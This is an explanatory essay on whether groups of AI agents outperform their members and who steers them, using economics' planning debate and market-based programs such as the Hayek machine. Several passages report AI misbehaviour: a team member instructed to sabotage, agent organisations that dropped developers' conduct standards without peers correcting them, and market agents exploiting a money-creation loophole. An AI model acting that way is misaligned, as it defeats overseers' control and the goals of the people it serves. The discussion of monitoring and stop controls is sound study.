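# Whether collectives of AI agents can exceed their members, and who steers them

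## What it means for a group of agents to exceed its members

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions with little human supervision. A collective is a set of agents whose actions affect one another's work, whether or not anyone designed them as a team. Most agents today run on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text. Developers combine agents in the hope that the group will do more than one agent could. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) credits such teams with designing new nanobodies (small antibody fragments) and generating hypotheses in chemistry, but describes their overall record against single agents as mixed. Economists have long argued about the human version of the problem, asking whether a central planner can run an economy, why firms exist when people could trade with each other, and,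 in mechanism design, which rules lead self-interested people to the result a designer wants.

Some authors use "agent" more loosely than the definition above, for any component that takes a prompt and returns a response. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) notes this usage and adopts it. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use the word for systems that autonomously plan and act towards complex goals, and list four capabilities: perception, planning, memory and execution. Much of the evidence on groups comes from agents in the loose sense, models that answer exam questions and receive each other's answers. Those experiments are better evidence of whether groups reason well than of what groups do once they can act.

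"Collective" is also deliberately broad. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines a multi-agent system as a computer-based system composed of several interacting intelligent agents. A collective also includes agents that different people launched for different purposes and that happen to use the same files.

### Four baselines

Researchers judge whether a group exceeded its members by comparing its score with a baseline, and they use at least four different baselines.

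The easiest standard for a group to meet is beating its average member, which organisational psychologists call weak synergy. Strong synergy means that the group matches or beats its strongest member. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, applied this stricter standard, the best-member baseline, to teams of four different language models that discussed each question for four rounds and then voted. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions).

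| Benchmark | Team | Team told which agent is the expert | Best single agent | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

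Unaided teams scored below their best member on every benchmark, but only MATH-500 shows a clear loss. On the other four, the shortfall is two points or less, too small to mean much with 100 questions. The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 41.1%, comes from Humanity's Last Exam and compares the team's 28% with the 47.5% in the last column, which no single member reached either. Teams that knew the expert beat the best single agent on four benchmarks, but the experimenters had picked that expert separately for each question, based on which models performed best on it, and nobody has that information in ordinary use.

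A group can also outperform its members simply by using more computing. Many apparent gains disappear against the equal-budget baseline, which gives one agent the same total computing as the whole group. A debate among five agents over three rounds takes 15 calls to the model, but in one test in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) it used about as many tokens (the word fragments that models process, and the usual measure of computing use) as 22 separate answers, because each agent also had to process what the others had written.

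The fourth baseline is the best answer picked from independent attempts. Agents work without contact, and a rule then selects one answer. The rule can be a vote, a check or, as an upper limit, a perfect judge who finds the right answer whenever any agent has produced it. Comparing a group with this baseline isolates the value of communication. In results that Choi and colleagues published in 2025, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyses, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a plain vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating 74.7%. The debate was 4.5 points more accurate than a single attempt, but it was 3.2 points less accurate than the vote and used more computation.

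Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the same tendency across nine studies. In 74% of 474 comparisons with repeated sampling or a matched budget, the communicating group did not beat the baseline. Groups had beaten a single attempt in 123 results, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the baseline was sampled repeatedly. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the 74% does not estimate how often groups fail in general. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) also reports that, on questions that require chaining several facts, one agent matched or beat groups with the same reasoning budget in three model families.

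If every agent starts from the same prompt, no message between them can contain information about the answer that the prompt lacked. Discussion can still help by adding computation, but then the fair comparison is with a single agent that uses as much computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi identifies three cases in which this theoretical argument doesn't hold: the agents have different pieces of the evidence, they have an outside means of checking answers, or they differ enough that their errors overlap less.

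### Faster, cheaper or newly possible

A hundred agents that each translate one chapter will finish a long book sooner than one agent would, but one agent could produce the same book given time. Most gains from teamwork are probably of this sort, and they depend on the task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* reports that teams tend to do well on work that splits into separate parts and badly on work in which each step depends on the one before. It also lists the drawbacks of teams: inconsistent versions, slow members that hold up the rest, and extra computing, energy and money.

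A stronger claim is that a group did what no member could do at all. The claim holds only if each member is limited by something other than time, such as evidence it lacks, systems it has no permission to use, or a working memory too small for the whole problem.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a case in which agents are limited by the evidence they hold. Five copies of a small 2024 model chose among four candidates. Each copy saw four shared criteria that favoured the wrong candidate and only two of the six criteria that favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate 18.2% of the time, against 1.0% for a vote among 30 isolated answers using nearly the same amount of compute. The group far outperformed its isolated members but still did worse than blind guessing, which scores 25%. When the experimenter replaced the real messages with ones about unrelated questions, debate scored 24.8%.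 A single copy with all the evidence scored 92.5% using about a thirtieth of the compute. Part of the problem was that all five agents mentioned all their private criteria in only 6% of cases. Stronger models may well do better, but if one agent can be given all the evidence, that is worth trying before building a team.

### Votes, checks and shared errors

Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by another. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. A majority vote is therefore right 64.8% of the time. At least one agent is right 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the time. If all three always make the same errors, both figures drop to 60%, the same as for one agent.

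A vote among independent agents can still be less accurate than the best member. If one of three agents is right 80% of the time and the other two are right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 74.4% of the time. That is above the members' average of 66.7% but below the best agent alone.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives two conditions for Condorcet's jury theorem: voters are right or wrong independently, and each is right with the same probability, greater than one half. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. When each agent is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75.3% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right less than half the time, larger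 groups do worse.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. A secret ballot does not guarantee it, because voters who never meet may still have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same bad method. Language models share many of these influences, and letting them talk can make the problem worse. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, debating agents agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five isolated attempts.

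In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that when ten models judged other models' work, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. Together, the ten supplied about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges. This matches a formula from survey statistics, which Bay and Yearick (2026) apply to repeated attempts by one model in *When More Sampling Hurts*. By this formula, *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand judges with the same average correlation would be worth fewer than five independent ones.

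When models share errors, a majority vote can do worse than the best single model. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The majority was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%. When models erred on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. They conclude from this that the collective "knows" the answer but no vote can extract it. The 98.4% figure doesn't show that the collective knows the answer, because each question had four options, and 15 programs guessing independently at random would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time.

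Variety among the models should help a group exceed its members. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) supports selecting answers by agreement between independently trained models, provided their errors don't coincide. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* reports that two diverse agents can match sixteen identical ones. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models are, the more their errors overlap, so variety may be scarcest among the models people most want to use.

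A reliable check avoids most of these difficulties. In the three-agent example, it raises the group's accuracy from 64.8% to 93.6%, because one right answer is enough even if the other two agents disagree. More attempts keep raising the chance that at least one answer is right. A vote, however, settles on the most common answer within a few dozen attempts, by Bay and Yearick's estimate, and if that answer is wrong, further attempts make it more likely to win. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) describes producing a right answer and recognising it as separate resources, and recognition needs some extra signal. Programmers can run code against tests, and proof assistants (programs that verify each step of a mathematical argument) can check proofs, but most fields have no check as good as these.

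Checks can also be wrong. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that an imperfect checker performs almost as well as a perfect one when there are few attempts, but its false acceptances limit accuracy when there are many. Suppose a checker passes every right answer and one in ten wrong answers, and the group submits the first answer that passes. The three agents then reach 89.4% accuracy, and further attempts could not raise it above 93.75%. On a hard problem, where each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, the same checker limits the group to about 9%. False acceptances therefore matter most on hard problems, where a large group might seem most worthwhile.

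### Who organises the group and who steers it

Groups differ in how they divide work among their members. Twenty agents might, for example, have two hundred faults to repair in a large program. A planner is a single decision-maker that gathers information about every fault and agent and works out the whole allocation. In a hierarchy, a lead agent or person assigns work by authority and may let others delegate further, so nobody at the top needs to know every detail. Developers call the lead agent an orchestrator if it splits the task and combines the results. In a market, agents bid for repairs, and prices and payments determine who gets which job and how much computing. A peer network has no appointed lead or prices. Its agents coordinate through messages or shared records, such as a list where each agent marks the fault it has taken. Real systems often mix these forms, and all of them have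 coordination overhead, which is the computing, time and errors that come from working together rather than from the task itself.

The teams that Pappu and colleagues studied were peer networks of small, older models, and their transcripts show one way such a group can fail to use its expert's knowledge. In exercises that required ranking items or candidates, non-experts often proposed a midpoint between their own view and the expert's, even when they knew who the expert was. In two of the three exercises, teams that compromised more did clearly worse, and larger teams fell further behind their expert. Compromising also reduced the influence of a member instructed to sabotage the group.

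Steering a group has four parts: setting its goal, allocating its work, monitoring it and being able to stop it. Different parties may handle each part. A company may write the goal while an orchestrator assigns the tasks, another firm's software monitors the logs and a cloud provider controls the machines. Writing the goal does not determine the aggregate goal, which is what the group as a whole is in effect working towards. The aggregate goal may differ from any member's instructions.

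Casper and Mindermann hold that monitoring must run independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own reports. They also ask that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through controls the agent cannot tamper with. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires a way for people to interrupt high-risk systems. Monitoring and stopping are both harder with a collective, because failures can arise from the interaction of agents that each passed their own tests, and halting one agent does not stop the work it has already handed to others.

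A group of agents can also perform better than a single agent while being less well controlled. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups with single agents on 12 tasks, set in a simulated consultancy and a software team. The groups did better at the business goals but followed less closely the standards of conduct that developers had set for the models. Agents working on a narrow part of a job dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others. A high score therefore doesn't show that a group was well controlled. Any case of agents working together raises two questions. The first is whether the group exceeded its members, and against which baseline. The second is who set its goal, who allocated its work, and who could have stopped it.

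## Central planning and the calculation debate

The most direct way to organise a collective is to have one planner gather the information and decide who does what. In the socialist calculation debate, between 1920 and 1945, economists argued about whether a planner could do this for a whole economy. They had in mind states that own all the factories, but much of the argument concerns what a single decision-maker can know and compute, and AI may change both.

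### Mises: without trade there are no prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a state that owns every means of production, from mines and machines to half-finished goods. People there can still swap the consumer goods they receive, so a cigar may come to be worth five cigarettes. But machines have no price, because the state owns them all and nobody buys or sells them.

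Mises thought this would make rational production impossible. The state can decide without any arithmetic that it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil, but it can't work out how to produce things cheaply. It might have to choose between using a river to generate electricity, extending a coal mine, and burning the coal it already has more efficiently. Each option uses different amounts of steel, labour and machinery over many years, and nobody can add tonnes of steel to hours of labour without a common unit, which market prices provide. Prices also reflect other people's plans, so a producer who can't make a profit at current prices learns that somebody else has a better use for the same inputs.

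Mises allowed for exceptions. The head of a farming household can see the whole process and needs no prices. A state-owned firm in a market economy can also calculate, because it can use the prices set by private trade around it. Most AI collectives today are more like these exceptions than like a planned economy. An orchestrator that runs on rented computers can compare the cost of two plans in dollars, because its owner pays a market price for computing.

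### Lange's planning board

Oskar Lange, a Polish socialist economist, answered Mises in 1936. In his scheme, as Jacek Kochanowicz describes it in a 1990 introduction to Mises's essay, the state keeps the factories and consumers buy what they like. Factory managers must keep costs as low as possible and expand output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. A Central Planning Board sets a price for every input, raising it when there is a shortage and lowering it when there is a surplus. Machines then have prices even though nobody owns them privately. Lange credited Mises with forcing socialists to face the problem, and suggested putting up a statue of him in the great hall of the planning board.

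Suppose a board has 60 hours of computing time to rent out each day, and a group of agents together request 120 − 10*p* hours when the price is *p*. The board doesn't know this formula. It tries a price of 4 and receives requests for 80 hours, which is 20 more than it has, so it raises the price to 6. The agents then request 60 hours, and the market clears.

How fast this happens depends on the size of the steps. If the board adds 0.05 to the price for every hour of excess demand, the price goes from 4 to 5, 5.5 and 5.75, and the distance to 6 halves each round. Adding 0.1 per hour would reach 6 in one step, but the board would have to know how strongly the agents react to prices to choose that number deliberately. If it adds 0.2 per hour, the price jumps to 8, 20 hours go unused, and the price drops back to 4, repeating the cycle forever.

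The board doesn't need to know why an agent wants computing time. An agent that has just found a promising approach requests more hours, one that is stuck requests fewer, and the board sees only the total. The board runs a market in which an official sets the prices. It never works out the whole allocation, so it isn't a planner in the strict sense. *Oskar Lange and the Competitive Solution* (2014) recounts that Mises emphasised that socialists, who had previously held that central planning was the only rational way to organise society, were now recommending competition.

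Control over such a group is divided. The board decides how many hours are available and can stop all work by withdrawing them. But an agent can request only what its budget covers, so whoever hands out the budgets strongly influences what the group works towards.

### Hayek: nobody has all the data

Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, shifted the debate to knowledge that is spread across many people. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic if one mind had all the facts, but no mind ever does. Experts may be able to assemble scientific knowledge, but an economy also depends on what he called "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle, which ship is sailing half empty, or which warehouse has spare stock. Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning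 that people can act on it but would struggle to put it into words.

Hayek argued that sending reports to the centre doesn't solve the problem, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters. He concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide, but that person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a tin mine closes, or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and users everywhere economise without needing to know which happened. Hayek added that even a single mind with all the data would need something like prices, because it could not rework the entire plan after every small change.

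Lange's procedure answers much of this objection. Like the users of tin, each agent that rents computing time knows its own situation and reacts to one number. But the procedure has trouble when the goods are not all alike. Suppose 30 of the 60 hours are on fast machines and 30 on slow ones, and at a price of 6 the agents want 45 fast hours and 15 slow ones. Total demand equals total supply, so the board leaves the price unchanged, even though the agents want 15 more fast hours than are available. The board needs separate prices for fast and slow hours, and perhaps further ones for memory, location and time of day. In Lange's scheme the board has to notice such differences itself, whereas in an open market a trader who notices one can profit by charging for it.

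Changing demand causes a different problem. If growing demand raises the market-clearing price by 0.5 every round, a board that closes half the gap each time will end up permanently 1 below the right price and 10 hours short. Hayek held that economic problems arise only because things change, so this is a significant defect. Faster computers can reduce it by running more rounds in the time it takes demand to change.

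Another question was why managers would follow the rules. Kochanowicz summarises Hayek's complaint that the scheme would need an army of controllers to check the managers' figures and compare them with methods the managers had never tried. By the time of *Socialist Calculation* (1940), his direct answer to Lange, Hayek regarded two older ideas as dead: planning in physical units without values, and having the authorities calculate the values themselves. The remaining dispute was over whether a state could imitate competition.

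### What AI could change

People who ask whether AI revives central planning often treat three objections as one: planning takes too much computation, the planner lacks the data, and some of the data exist only because people trade.

Of the problems with central planning, computation is the easiest to deal with. In his 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that even computers would need 30,000 years to draw up a fully detailed plan for one year. Lange, by contrast, came to think that an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second.

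For the simplest kind of plan, Lange was right. Suppose making a tonne of steel takes 0.2 tonnes of coal, and mining a tonne of coal takes 0.1 tonnes of steel. To deliver 98 tonnes of steel to customers, the planner must order 100 tonnes of steel and 20 of coal, because the mine uses 2 tonnes of the steel. With thousands of products the equations have the same form, *x* = *Ax* + *d*, where *x* is the total to produce, *A* lists how much of each product goes into a unit of each other product, and *d* is what customers want. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, solved such a system for 2,600 sectors in about a hundredth of a second. Real plans also involve delays, indivisible jobs and uncertainty, which make exact solutions much harder, though markets don't find exact solutions either.

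A fast solver doesn't help if the numbers in *A* and *d* are wrong. *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014) argues that economists lost sight of this. Their models assumed that all information was available and unchanging, which made planning look like algebra and left out how the planner would get the information. AI seems most likely to help with getting it, because AI can turn sales records, sensor readings and conversations into data that a central office can use. But it can't recover information that nobody recorded, and a factory manager who benefits from hiding spare capacity can still try to hide it.

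The objection about trade holds even if the planner can read every record and every mind. Nobody knows what a new kind of chip is worth until buyers have had to choose between it and other uses for the money. The figure doesn't exist before that choice, so no database could contain it. This is why Maltsev could say that 30,000 years of computer time would not have rescued socialism.

An AI trained on past prices could probably fill the gap for a while. Mises thought people's memories of the competitive economy might similarly hold off collapse for a time, but that the old methods would stop making sense as conditions changed. What an AI had learned from a market's records would also become outdated once the market was gone.

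Lange's best answer is that posted prices also make people choose. When the agents request 80 hours at a price of 4, they create information that nobody had before. This works for goods that already exist and buyers with real budgets, but less well for investment, where somebody must judge whether to build a machine that nobody has used yet. Lange left the overall rate of investment to the board, and nobody in his scheme risks their own money on these judgments.

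### A model in which AI favours the centre

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning. The model is about who should own what when contracts can't cover everything. In the paper's example, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort. Ownership matters because it determines what each party would have if they stopped working together, and so how much effort is worth making.

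Two numbers drive the result. The first, λ, is the factor by which effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs both cafés together. The other, α, is the share of that effort's value that a manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to produce more if

λ > 1 + 3α.

The 3 comes from the way the model divides the proceeds. Each party receives its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join. Under that rule, what a manager can do alone counts three times as much as what the manager can do with headquarters but without the other café. If managers could get half the value alone, coordination would have to make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable to guarantee that central ownership is better. Central ownership may still be better below that level.

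Now suppose a café is useless without its manager's local knowledge, and the manager can't pass that knowledge on. If headquarters owns the cafés, it gains nothing and the managers have less reason to make an effort, so local ownership is always better, as Hayek concluded. If AI can write the knowledge down, headquarters can own it along with the café, and the inequality above again determines who should own the cafés.

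AI also raises the number of cafés that headquarters can keep track of. With *N* cafés, of which it can handle *K*, the condition becomes

λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For ten cafés and α = 0.5, λ must exceed about 3.2 if headquarters can handle five of them, but only about 1.6 if it can handle all ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite as early evidence a computer system that Mrs. Fields Cookies used in the 1980s to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart moved decisions about each shop's stock to its head office. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Most of this happened before today's AI, and concentration has many causes. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that the trend need not continue. They list reasons to keep decisions local even if AI makes all of them: signals take time to travel, connections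 fail, and no contract between machines can cover every possibility.

The model assumes that local knowledge already exists and only needs to be moved. It therefore answers the objection about missing data well and, through *K*, the one about computation, but it doesn't address data that come only from trade. The cookie company could forecast demand because customers kept choosing whether to buy, and it could work out its costs because flour and wages had market prices. Mises's state-owned firm was in the same position. The evidence supports larger planned organisations inside a market economy, which is an important change if it continues, but it has little bearing on whether an economy could do without the market.

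Centralisation could also reduce the supply of new local knowledge. If headquarters copies everything a manager learns, the manager may have less reason to learn anything. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig similarly warn that centralisation could weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills.

### A benchmark that the planner could hardly lose

Fernández Salguero tested planning against markets in simulated economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The planner received a slightly wrong estimate of demand, solved the equations described above and gave priority to essential goods. In the basic market, firms adjusted output over ten rounds while prices rose and fell with excess demand. A second version of the market had smoother prices and a larger buffer of supply. A scoring program then added up eleven kinds of harm, including shortages, inequality, pollution and violations of rights, so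 lower scores are better.

| | Planner | Basic market | Market with larger buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, ten training economies | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Average loss, five further economies | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |
| Unmet essential demand in a fuel crisis | 0.077 | 0.781 | 0.672 |

The planner beat the market with the larger buffer in all fifteen economies, under each of the 25 ways of weighting the harms. A search for conditions that would make the planner lose found none, but it ran for only eighteen steps in each of five kinds of economy.

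Fernández Salguero is unusually frank about why. The program assigned firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm. No firm could enter an empty sector, however high the price went, whereas the planner supplied every sector. The planner also had a rule to bring essential goods up to at least 94% of demand where capacity allowed, which closely matched one of the scoring program's measures. The markets had no emergency policy. The code fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. The scoring program also counted everything the planner produced as available to customers. In the steel example, it would count all 100 tonnes, including the 2 that the mine had used up.

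Fernández Salguero concludes that the benchmark does not show planning to be better in practice. It also tests little of the calculation debate. The planner received the true production table and every sector's capacity, and its estimates of demand were off by only about 3%, so most of Hayek's problem was absent. Mises's problem was absent too, because the scoring program set the value of everything. The remaining problem was computation, which a modern computer was always likely to handle.

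The benchmark also did not test polycentric planning, despite its title. A polycentric system has several centres with some independence and overlapping authority, such as regional councils that hold their own budgets and can challenge a central target. The simulated planner averaged information from the regions, but the regions made no decisions.

### What copies of one model don't share

A thousand copies of one language model have the same training, so they start with the same general knowledge and skills. Hayek's argument applies to what each copy comes to know separately, which depends mainly on its context, its tools and its owner's data.

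Context is what an agent has read and done during its current work. One copy may have found that a repair breaks another part of the program, and the others won't know until it tells them. This knowledge is easy to send because it is already text, but there can be a lot of it. A hundred agents that have each read 50,000 tokens of different material hold five million tokens between them. The longest inputs that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention are about a million tokens, so an orchestrator with that capacity would have to leave out at least four-fifths. The agents can send summaries, but then they have to guess what the orchestrator will need, much as Hayek's statisticians did. The orchestrator can also search the full records if it knows what to look for.

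When one planner can take in all the relevant information, it may be hard to beat. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment, a single copy of a model that saw all the evidence did far better than five copies that each saw part of it and had to share what they saw.

Tools are harder to share than context. An agent with access to a laboratory or a company's payment system can report what it finds, but the report doesn't let anyone else run the next experiment or make the next payment. A planner can still direct such an agent, but it relies on the agent's reports to learn what happens.

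More bandwidth doesn't help a central planner get information that its owners have a reason to withhold. If two companies' agents negotiate, for example, each may know the highest price its company would pay, and neither company wants that figure sent to a common planner.

Some useful facts about a collective don't exist in advance, even when all its agents are copies with the same owner. Nobody may know which approach to a hard problem is worth another thousand hours of computing until several agents have worked on it. A planner can order those attempts, so this is less of an obstacle than it was for Mises's state. The planner still needs a way to compare the results, and prices are one candidate. The computer scientist Eric Baum applied Hayek's idea to programs whose parts trade with one another.

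### Central direction as a route to superintelligence

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, consider what might follow once AI reaches human-level general intelligence. They describe superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, and one of their four routes to it is a collective of human-level agents. A research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could, and they argue that a collective of AI agents might do the same by splitting up problems, specialising, and working around the limit on how much context one agent can handle. Companies could design such collectives deliberately, or they could emerge from a market in AI services.

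They think both markets and central direction could work. The case for central direction rests partly on bandwidth. People talk and read slowly, so large human organisations need many layers of managers, each of whom passes on a fraction of what they hear. AI agents can exchange far more information. An AI chief executive might "talk" to every employee, which would reduce the need for those layers. The agents might also be copies with closely matching goals, which would weaken Hayek's worry about managers who cheat.

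Bandwidth solves only part of the problem. An AI that holds ten thousand conversations at once would probably run as many copies, each hearing something different. If each copy learned just 500 tokens' worth of useful information, another five million tokens would have to be combined. Layers of management could then return among the copies that make up the AI chief executive. How far that happens depends on how much one agent can take in and use at once, the *K* in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's formula, not on how fast messages travel.

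The comparison with human institutions is also weakest for copies of one model. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups mainly to parallel work and the variety that comes from specialisation. They call it an open question how far a group of identical models can benefit from such variety, and note that today's AI collectives often gain from parallel work instead. Their argument is about what might be possible, and they don't test it against the equal-budget baseline.

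A central planner helps the people in charge by giving them an obvious place to set the goal, see the whole allocation and order a stop. But whoever controls the planner also controls everything it directs, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can become political power. The people watching also have a smaller *K* than the planner, so even if they can stop a million agents with one command, they may not know enough about what the agents are doing to tell when they should.

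## Programs run as markets, from the Hayek machine to Economy of Minds

A market is one alternative to a central planner, and since about 1980 computer scientists have been building programs that work at least partly as markets.

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) simulated a network of sensors and computers that mapped vehicle traffic. A machine with a task to hand out, called the manager, broadcasts a description of the task, the requirements and a deadline. Idle machines bid on the announcement that suits them best, and the manager awards the contract. In the simulation, sensors favored the nearest manager, and managers chose among the bids to get different types of sensors spread across their area. A contractor can split its task and contract out the parts, so the machines organize themselves into a hierarchy. The protocol is only partly a market, because bids list a machine's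 position and equipment but no prices.

Miller and Drexler (1988) added money in *Markets and Computation*. In their "agoric system", named after the Greek word for a marketplace, programs pay for processor time and storage and pass the cost on to whoever uses their services. To avoid waste, a program then needs only to sell its output for more than its inputs cost. Miller and Drexler expected programs to form "firms" that would handle small jobs without trade, because negotiating and keeping accounts for those jobs would cost more than they saved. They pictured these firms as "islands of central direction in a sea of trade".

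*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) presents WALRAS, a system that divides resources among programs and closely resembles Lange's planning board. It runs a separate auction for each good. Agents report how much they would buy at every possible price, whereas Lange's board learns only how much they want at the current one. In the earlier example of renting out 60 hours of computing, the agents' reports would add up to 120 − 10*p*, and the auction would find the price of 6 in one round. With several goods it takes more rounds, because each price affects demand for the others. Wellman could guarantee that prices settle if a rise in one price never reduces demand for another good. Goods that agents use together, such as processor time and memory, can violate that condition.

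### The Hayek machine

In all these systems, people wrote the agents and the market only allocated work or resources among them. Eric Baum wanted a market that would also produce the agents. The main difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which actions or agents deserve reward for a result. If a group succeeds after 300 steps, some steps were essential and others were useless or harmful, but the final reward doesn't show which are which.

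John Holland had proposed a partial answer in the 1980s, the "bucket brigade", in which each rule that acts pays the rules that acted just before it. But many rules could be active at once and share the reward. Baum and Durdanovic (2000) point out in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* that a rule could then profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if it did harm.

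Their Hayek machine sells the whole world to one agent at a time. Each agent is a small program with some money. It simulates its next moves, estimates how much the resulting position is worth, and bids that amount or all its money, whichever is less. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, makes its moves, and collects any reward and the price the next owner pays. An agent that becomes rich enough funds a slightly altered copy of itself and takes a share of the copy's profits. Every agent pays a small tax on the computing it uses, and the system removes any agent whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

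Baum designed the economy around strict property rules. Everything has an owner, and trades between agents neither create nor destroy money. No owner has to sell, because it can outbid everyone else at no cost by paying itself. If agents trade only when it is profitable, a newcomer can earn money only by increasing the group's total earnings from the world. Under these conditions, according to *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (Baum, 1996), the price of an agent's turn comes to estimate the future reward from using that agent.

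The main test was a puzzle in which the agents had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks among three other stacks. They received a reward only when the copy was complete and one of them declared it finished. The best run solved almost 90% of problems with stacks of 200 blocks in three colours, whereas the other learning methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried managed at most eight blocks. Hundreds of agents acted in turn. Some removed wrong blocks, about a thousand competed to add right ones, and others declared the job done. These runs had a built-in function for counting correct blocks, and without it the machine reached about 50 blocks. Other versions learned to restore 80% of Rubik's cubes scrambled by 20 quarter-turns, and to solve 15 of the puzzles sold with the sliding-car game Rush Hour.

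Breaking the property rules made the system perform much worse. When agents had a way to create money, they learned to exploit it and left the hard problems unsolved. When money drained out too fast, the population collapsed into essentially random programs. When the highest bidder had only the best chance of winning, rather than a guaranteed win, the system never got past six blocks.

The group exceeded its members, each of which made only tens of moves in a much longer solution. But a single program can also solve the puzzle. Baum and Durdanovic mention a recursive method, designed by people, that copies a stack of any height. The market learned a solution from rewards, which is impressive but doesn't show that the problem needed a group.

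Other researchers had trouble repeating the success. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, rebuilt a later version with a few changes. When they supplied the five agents that together solve the block puzzle, the system quickly reached stacks of 30. When it had to discover its own agents, it typically got no further than stacks of five. They wrote that making the machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

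Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, describe a more recent variant in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Its designers proved that the group acts optimally once no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The proof doesn't guarantee that learning will reach that state.

### How Economy of Minds works

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, replaced Baum's small programs with language models. All the agents in a run use the same model, which doesn't change, and they differ only in their prompts, the written instructions they follow. John (2026), in *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, gives the size of these societies as 10 to 17 agents. Each agent has a wake-up condition, instructions for acting, a fixed bid and some wealth. A task proceeds through repeated auctions:

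1. Each agent looks at the current state of the work and decides whether its wake-up condition holds.
2. Of the agents that wake, the one with the highest bid wins the turn.
3. The winner pays its bid to the winner of the previous turn. The first winner pays "the house", so that money leaves the economy.
4. The winner acts and collects any reward that follows.

If the winner bids *b* and receives reward *r*, wealth changes as follows:

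winner's wealth ← winner's wealth − *b* + *r*

previous winner's wealth ← previous winner's wealth + *b*

Agents pay rent at regular intervals between tasks, and the system removes those that have run out of money. It then adds new agents, using a language model to alter a wealthy agent's prompt for some and correct a failed agent's prompt for others.

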